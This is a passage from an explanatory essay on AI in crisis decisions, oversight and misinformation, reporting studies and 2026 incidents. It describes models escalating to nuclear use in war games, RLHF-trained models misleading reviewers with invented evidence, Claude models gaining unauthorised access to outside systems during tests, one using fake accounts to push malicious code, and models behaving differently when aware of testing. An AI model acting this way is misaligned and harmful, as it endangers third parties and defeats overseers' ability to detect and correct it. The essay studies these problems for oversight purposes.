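Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had AI models run eight countries during a simulated 14-day crisis. The models, which are now long out of date, chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

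In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between newer models, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities.

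| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games in which it launched all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often models chose all-out war, because the game sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars but not Gemini's only one, which the model chose itself.

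GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason not to judge how a model will act under a deadline by how it acts without one.

The models' predictions were often reasonable but sometimes failed when it mattered most. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that its opponent's empty threats were hiding preparations for a nuclear strike, but it predicted only another threat and lost to a strike on that turn. A human leader might have noticed the danger by reading Gemini's full reasoning, but not from the prediction alone.

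No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but the rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The victory conditions did not take deaths into account. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that the writings on nuclear strategy from which models learn contain far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, and discuss their doubts in private.

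The models tested by Jensen and colleagues look much more restrained than those in Payne's games, since each recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about crises. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure is a share of games rather than of individual decisions. His games had about 31 decisions each, and with a 2% chance of nuclear use at every decision, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the different models and the way a crisis builds up over many turns. Threats were common in both studies, and Jensen and colleagues' models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers about crises.

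### Comparisons with human players

To tell whether AI is more dangerous than the people it might advise, researchers need to give both the same choices. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), national security experts and AI models played a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Some models were more aggressive when researchers asked directly for a team's actions, and others when researchers had them simulate a discussion between players.

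*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four simulated crises. In the first round, a model chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would produce with three to six options per choice. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The result gives little reason to expect a model to act as a human would once a crisis is under way, though disagreeing with the students is not necessarily a fault.

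Small changes in a question can also change the answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. Their average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the question began by telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. A government that tested an adviser this way might think it much more cautious than it would be in use. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

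None of these studies includes a human leader who decides whether to follow the AI's advice. They can show that a model sometimes gives reckless advice, but not how often a leader would follow it.

### How governments and armed forces use AI

AI is already common in military offices. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon later added a version of ChatGPT approved for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and 3 million people have access to special versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Much of the work is probably routine, but some of it informs decisions, such as using AI to generate reports for Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials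 boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

AI's contribution to combat decisions is less certain. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Neither fact shows that a model influenced a decision to use force.

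More has been reported about AI systems that help choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US commanders used one called Maven extensively in the war against Iran, and got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000. But a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

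Early reports can be wrong. Some claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the results reflected the level of certainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. It is also much harder to find out what presidents and prime ministers privately ask chatbots than how many Pentagon employees have accounts.

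Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers rely too heavily on AI. In their experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to over-rely on AI than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers in a survey, and commanders in a war may behave differently.

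Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

### How AI could improve leaders' decisions

The Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the computer, and a good AI adviser could prevent similar mistakes. If the president's adviser really were right 80% of the time, it would answer no in four out of five false alarms. That answer would lower her confidence that the attack was real from 70% to 37%.

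AI can also disagree with a leader without risking a career, whereas Mao dismissed the minister who warned him about famine. A leader can ask an AI for the best case against her plan at any hour, without revealing her doubts to anyone else. Panda and Reddie suggest a similar use in war games, where AI could help human players think through how an enemy might respond.

A leader can ask an AI adviser to argue against her plans, but she can also ignore its objections. A minister who resigns over a war shows how seriously he takes his objection, and he can explain it to parliament or the press. An AI gives up nothing by objecting, and people outside the room may never hear what it said. A leader who replaces her critics with an AI critic could therefore face less opposition even while hearing more counterarguments.

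An AI adviser that reads thousands of reports in a minute might find the one that exposes a false alarm. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that leaders in a crisis often need to slow down and imagine the other side's point of view, and that fast, unemotional advice may make this harder.

### When an AI adviser makes a leader safer

It matters a lot whether the leader knows how her adviser behaves when she is wrong. The adviser that answers yes in 95% of real attacks looks excellent if her staff test it only on real attacks. They would also have to test it on false alarms to discover that it answers yes to 85% of those.

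The president's staff could test for flattery by giving two copies of the AI the same evidence, then telling one that the president expects an attack and the other that she doesn't. If the answers follow her opinion, they are worth little. To test for overconfidence, the staff would need to compare many of the AI's past forecasts with what happened, and even a long record on elections or prices might not show whether the AI would be overconfident in a nuclear crisis.

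The leader also needs evidence that has not passed through the same model. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control protects people much less if the leader knows only what an AI has told her. A radar operator or an ambassador with direct knowledge of the situation could correct her if they can reach her and aren't relying on the same AI.

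An AI adviser is safer when there is time to check its advice and someone has the power to refuse. During a pandemic, a health minister can compare an AI's forecast with new hospital figures every week and change course. A president who thinks missiles will land in ten minutes has no time to do this. A launched missile also can't be recalled, whereas South Africa's courts were able to overrule part of Mbeki's HIV policy after it had begun.

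## Whether misinformed or dependent humans can oversee AI

Human control is also supposed to protect people from AI itself. If a model behaves dangerously, somebody has to notice and then correct it or switch it off. People may become worse at this if AI misleads them or does too much of their thinking, and the worry goes roughly like this:

1. To control an AI system, people have to be able to tell when it is wrong or harmful.
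2. AI can weaken this ability by misleading people, letting their skills fade or becoming their only source of evidence.
3. People will then correct or stop fewer dangerous systems.
4. A catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI is therefore more likely.

In the earlier formula, d + h × f, the second danger here is AI. Poor oversight raises *f*, the chance that the response fails. It can also raise *h*, the chance that a dangerous system exists, because developers train models on human judgements, and a person who approves a wrong answer helps teach the model to give similar ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI eventually builds its own successors, occasional flaws in their goals could accumulate, becoming more common and harder to explain until people can no longer control the systems.

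Several groups might catch a dangerous AI system. Suppose reviewers, company managers and regulators each miss 20% of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are independent. Then 0.8% of dangerous systems get past all three. If each group misses 40%, 6.4% get past, which is eight times as many. But in practice managers learn about a model from reviewers, regulators learn from companies, and voters learn from all of them, so one reviewer's mistake can mislead everyone else.

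### Reviewers

Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF, a training method based on human ratings, had this effect on two small models that are long out of date. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. These reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

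| Task and type of training | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

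The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the first case, reviewers did worse than chance. Some wrong answers came with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and the programs became harder to read.

Developers learn much less from reviewers' approval when reviewers approve more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers approve 70% of the right ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being right. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 52%, so the developer learns almost nothing from their approval.

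The reviewers' usual checks worked less well because the model had changed, not because their abilities had declined. More time might have helped a lot, because the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. The experiment is good evidence that hurried people can train a model to mislead them, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models or with reviewers who have better tools.

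The most obvious tool for overseeing AI is another AI, and for some jobs there is no realistic alternative. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

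Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending a minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is some evidence that it worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also checking the work of other Claude models, which might share its blind spots.

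### Companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

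Anthropic relied on Claude to produce these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that kind of task was. If Claude tends to misjudge its own contribution, the 26% could be too high or too low. The figure covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the company's safety work depends on Claude.

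People review very little of what Anthropic's AI agents do. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. This may be enough if the system ranks the transcripts well, but if it ranks the week's most serious case 200th, probably nobody will read it.

People still make many of the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Expertise is therefore still useful, but the person may never examine the details Claude decides, which is where many errors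 would be. If programmers learn less when AI does the work, as some experiments suggest, fewer of them will be able to examine those details later.

METR's reviews help outsiders judge Anthropic's safety claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The models' limited abilities are only a temporary reassurance, since AI models are improving quickly.

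The public could not have reached the same judgement, because the reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Outside evaluators have since gained more access. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that in October six METR staff received almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.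 Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was easier for outsiders to judge because the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

Experts with good access can also disagree with a company about how close it is to danger. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. In November, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

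### Regulators and legislators

METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of this information has to come from the developers, who have an interest in how legislators interpret it. Anthropic, for example, wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were best explained by a faulty test setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals. A senator who read only that letter might have seen no reason to worry about the models. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

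More honest letters would solve only part of the problem, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). When a model does well on an alignment test, it can be hard to tell whether training improved its behaviour or only taught it to pass that kind of test. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists who don't profit from faster development can form their own views. Publication would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to a company.

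Alignment researchers don't seem to check one another's work often. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or similar check of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only rater.

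Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators can use this target because they have long records and know the main ways aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI.

These problems weaken oversight, but AI did not cause most of them. Companies kept secrets from regulators long before chatbots existed, and a young science would lack settled methods even if everyone reasoned perfectly. The problems still leave regulators with little margin for error if their staff also come to rely on AI for their judgements.

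### Voters, and asking AI about AI

Voters don't need to understand how a model works, but they need some idea of whom to believe when an AI company and its critics disagree. Many may ask a chatbot, and would then be relying on a product whose maker could lose a lot of money if the public demanded strict regulation.

Grok was once instructed to ignore some criticism of Elon Musk, which shows that a chatbot's answers about its own maker can be slanted, but not that this is common. To find out how common it is, researchers could ask several chatbots to rate every AI company's safety record. If one chatbot gives its maker 8 out of 10 and the others give that company 6, the chatbot may be biased toward its maker, or it may rate all companies generously. Bias is more likely if it rates the other companies no higher than the other chatbots do.

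Chatbots that flatter users could give distorted answers about AI even if no company wanted them to. For example, they could tell worried users that AI is out of control and enthusiastic users that the fears are overblown.

A model's statement that it is safe is weak evidence, because a safe model would probably say so, but so would a dangerous one if training had rewarded reassuring answers. A specific criticism is much more useful because people can check it without trusting the model. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude's approval of that assessment should count for very little, but if it points out a mistake in the argument, that is helpful whatever its goals are.

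### When people need the ability they have lost

People who have become worse at judging AI may also be unable to tell that they have. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so they reject 5% of all answers. A year later they reject 4%. The model may have improved, so that only 8% of its answers are wrong and reviewers still catch half of the errors. Or the model may be just as bad as before, while reviewers now catch only 40% of its errors. The company can't tell which happened from the rejection rate alone, and it would naturally prefer to believe that the model improved.

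However, people can often break the circle with evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion of themselves. In this example, the company could slip 100 answers it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work. If they catch about 50, the model has probably improved. If they catch about 40, the reviewers have probably gotten worse.

Independent models can help too, although different companies' models share many errors. A detection method may also work only on the kind of problem it was designed for. Wen and colleagues tested one that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it did no better than chance on errors that had arisen by accident.

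Outside testers have already found important problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with the model's usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

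Ten attempts would reveal a behaviour this common about 90% of the time. But if a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, 43 attempts would have less than a 0.5% chance of revealing it. A good result can also be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

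Incidents are harder to explain away, and people don't need to understand a model to see that it has broken into someone's computer. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The Senate subcommittee hearing where Painter spoke was about attacks by AI agents. In these cases, at least, the companies and legislators learned of the problems while there was still time to act.

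But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In March 2026, METR was confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). An early version of the model had already gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, because the incident happened before the release, but nobody could take the incident into account.

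People are therefore most likely to break the circle when failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. This will be much harder if failures are rare, or if harm builds up slowly while the work still looks good. For those cases, some reviewers inside and outside the companies need to keep practising without AI, and they need far more than three minutes for each answer.

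## The case against an AI-driven collapse of shared knowledge

Most of the dangers described so far have not happened on a large scale, and many researchers who study misinformation doubt that they will. Their objections are strong against some mechanisms and weak against others.

### People mostly find the falsehoods they want

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were free and plentiful long before AI could write them, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, reads most of them. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online almost anywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. AI doesn't give people more time to read, so most of the extra falsehoods will go unread.

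More convincing falsehoods might not change much either. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one. If AI made false articles three times as attractive and left reliable ones unchanged, the false share of their reading would rise from about 2% to about 6%. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content.

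In a later essay, *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay add evidence about political persuasion. One team showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans choose in general elections. Cheaper propaganda of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to transform public opinion.

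The biggest gap in this argument is that it doesn't account for personal conversations with chatbots. In 2023 Simon and colleagues considered whether chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside in a footnote as "entirely speculative". Since then, experiments have shown that a conversation with AI can change opinions more than advertisements usually do. Hundreds of millions of people have also started bringing their questions to chatbots by choice, so a chatbot doesn't have to interrupt them as a campaign does.

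Chatbots can also satisfy a demand that nobody could meet before. A man who suspects his neighbours of spying on him won't find an article that confirms it, but a flattering chatbot may write him one. Simon and colleagues thought existing falsehoods met most of the demand, because the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports. Their argument is plausible for politics, but not for private fears like this one.

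Demand for misinformation can also change. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that misinformation can erode shared standards of truth as well as mislead people about particular facts. Someone who stops trusting newspapers for this reason may later want more falsehoods. Low demand also doesn't protect people who have to read whatever they receive, such as the staff of an employment tribunal sent a thousand AI-written claims.

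The objection is therefore strong when the worry is a flood of generated articles and images, at least in the rich democracies that supply most of the evidence. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits. It predicts larger effects where AI helps groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, or where a government controls AI development and can build its preferred narratives into the models. The objection is much weaker when the worry is chatbots or overloaded institutions.

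### The predicted election chaos did not arrive

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

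The other 39 cases were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. Someone in India made an opposition leader appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" from a real video. Such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in one American collection of election misinformation, and more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, AI also did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, which were about pet-eating and hurricane relief.

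These counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed, and people are least likely to notice the best ones. They also leave out most private conversations with chatbots. But people had predicted a visible wave of deception, and that did not happen. Similar warnings before the 2020 US election had also proved wrong.

AI was much more common in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project thinks even the new figure is almost certainly too low. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee that showed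 the Democratic candidate James Talarico speaking in a video he had never filmed.

That is a huge increase, but $137 million is less than 1% of the $15 billion that Simon and Altay report for the whole 2024 cycle. Some AI propaganda isn't meant to fool anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often use AI in obvious or promotional ways, to reduce legal risks and protect their reputations. The number of advertisements also doesn't show how many votes they changed, and researchers have had only a month since the election to study this.

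Another case from 2026 fits the sceptics' argument less well. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution is the main obstacle. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories, attributed to seven imaginary journalists, in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of them. AI helped with distribution here by producing work good enough to fool editors who already had an audience. It isn't clear how many people read or believed the stories.

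The absence of serious AI disruption in the 2024 elections should lower estimates of how much damage deepfakes will do in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters. If AI had a 2% chance of seriously disrupting any given national election, there would still be about a 36% chance of 50 elections in a row without serious disruption.

People who fear a collapse can't dismiss every calm election by saying the harm is still coming. In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology says that anyone who thought the danger had passed after 2024 needs to wake up. She may be right, since the technology has improved. But unless a forecast like this gives a date by which the harm should appear, no election can count as evidence against it.

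### The institutions were already weak

The writer Cory Doctorow agrees that AI makes it harder to know what is true, but blames an older problem. In *The actual epistemic crisis* (Doctorow, 2026), he compares AI's effect to an opportunistic infection, which mainly harms people whose immune systems are already weak.

Nobody can personally judge whether every food additive, building code and car brake is safe, so people rely on expert agencies, which are supposed to hear evidence from everyone and explain their decisions in public. Someone who can't evaluate a vaccine can still see whether a regulator is full of former drug company executives. Doctorow argues that companies have captured many of these agencies, citing the American drug regulator's record on the opioid OxyContin. On this view, people who refuse vaccines are often reacting to a real failure of regulation but drawing a bad conclusion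 from it. Scam calls that claim to come from a bank work for a similar reason, since real banks also phone customers and demand personal information before they explain why.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease* that misinformation is often a symptom of a deeper public malaise, which debunking and censorship won't cure. A government that removed every deepfake from the internet would still face citizens who distrust it for other reasons.

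Much of this seems right. Americans distrusted their institutions long before ChatGPT, and AI had nothing to do with the historical disasters discussed earlier. But if institutions are already weak, even a modest amount of extra confusion could do serious damage, so Doctorow's diagnosis is partly a reason to worry more about AI.

Doctorow's diagnosis also doesn't cover the danger that AI could weaken healthy institutions. Doctors in an excellent hospital could lose their skills because the AI works well and they see no need to practise. Citizens who trust an honest regulator could still let it replace its scientists with a model that nobody can check. Doctorow's examples, which come mostly from the United States, show that distrust has causes besides AI, but they can't show how much of the future damage AI will cause.

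### Societies have adapted before

Earlier technologies also made people fear for the truth. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a US bill from 1912 that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. The bill failed in the Senate, and newspapers and courts still learned to use photographs. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare AI models with writing, print and internet search, which also let people use information that others had produced. If the comparison is good, we should be able to learn something about AI's future from the history of these technologies.

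Narayanan and Kapoor defended a broader version of this view in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". But Farrell points out in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that they don't rule out sweeping social, economic and political consequences, and that they mainly want to build systems that can withstand unexpected shocks.

Adaptation can also take a long time. Courts in early modern Europe executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, many of them more than a century after the printing press arrived. Printing may not have caused the executions, but access to more books didn't stop them quickly.

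The best reason to doubt the analogy is that AI could speed up technological change while human thought and institutions stay at their current pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI capable of doing research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate the mismatch, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes.

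Suppose a society needs 30 years to adapt to a new information technology. If such a technology arrives once a century, the society is badly adapted for 30 years out of every 100, but if one arrives every ten years, the society is always badly adapted.

However, new tools can speed up adaptation. Computer checks allowed mathematicians to certify the enormous Riemann proof within a day of its release. How quickly people can adapt probably differs from one danger to another. They have more than a century of experience with doctored photographs, so they may adapt to deepfakes fairly quickly. Lost expertise is harder to recover from, because rebuilding a profession can take decades.

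### AI may do more good than harm

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about speed, but they think AI's effect on human reasoning will probably be positive overall. An AI fact-checker could add missing context to a misleading post almost immediately, a job volunteers now do on X through Community Notes. It could also discuss a complicated question for as long as someone wanted, while human opponents on social media soon lose patience. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect competition to help, because they assume users will prefer honest and reliable models.

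They also hope that AI will earn trust by making forecasts that people can check. A good public record of such forecasts would be much better evidence of reliability than a confident tone. When they wrote, expert forecasters still beat the best AI models, but in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

Chatbots also seem to inform ordinary users reasonably well. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. People who used them to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently rejected false claims about rigged voting machines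 and mass voter fraud.

Williams expects chatbots to move public opinion towards experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) reports his argument that social media gave more influence to the beliefs and biases of the general public, while AI models are a "technocratising force" that returns some of that influence to specialists. The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey responses, and reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the most popular chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots will polarise users by flattering them, although a nudge in one conversation may not last. And if the experts are wrong, chatbots may give everyone the same wrong answer.

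All these benefits depend on people recognising good advice. Fact-checking works best when people already agree on what counts as evidence, and a collapse of shared knowledge would remove that agreement. Trust based on past accuracy takes time to build, and there might not be enough time if a century of change arrived in a decade. Competition will reward honesty only if users can tell it from flattery, and in experiments people were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them.

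The technology has its own weaknesses. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves. Forecasting contests also reward accuracy on questions whose answers are soon known. But if an AI estimated the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year, people would need about 300 years without a war to have strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

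Even if AI improves knowledge on average, it could still make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose it prevents ordinary mistakes that kill 100,000 people a year, but creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a shared error that kills 200 million. That error would kill an average of 200,000 people a year, twice the number saved, even though society would look safer in 999 years out of 1,000.

These numbers are invented, and AI might reduce the chance of the largest errors too. On current evidence, AI probably helps many people know more than they otherwise would. Anyone who predicts a collapse needs to explain why societies would not use the same tools to repair the damage.

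### Whether "catastrophe" is the right word

Someone who accepts that AI will damage shared knowledge might still object to calling the result a catastrophe. Nobody has traced a complete path from persuasion, flattery, dependence or lost trust to a million deaths without adding a pandemic, a war, a repressive government or some other danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to have found one. They value better reasoning largely because it would help people handle most of the other challenges they describe, such as new weapons and AI takeover.

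Research on extreme AI risks has a wider problem with evidence. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how institutions use AI. The review is about people losing control of AI, so it doesn't directly test the claim about shared knowledge. But an account of how AI could make trust collapse can also be unsubstantiated if it shows only that each step is possible.

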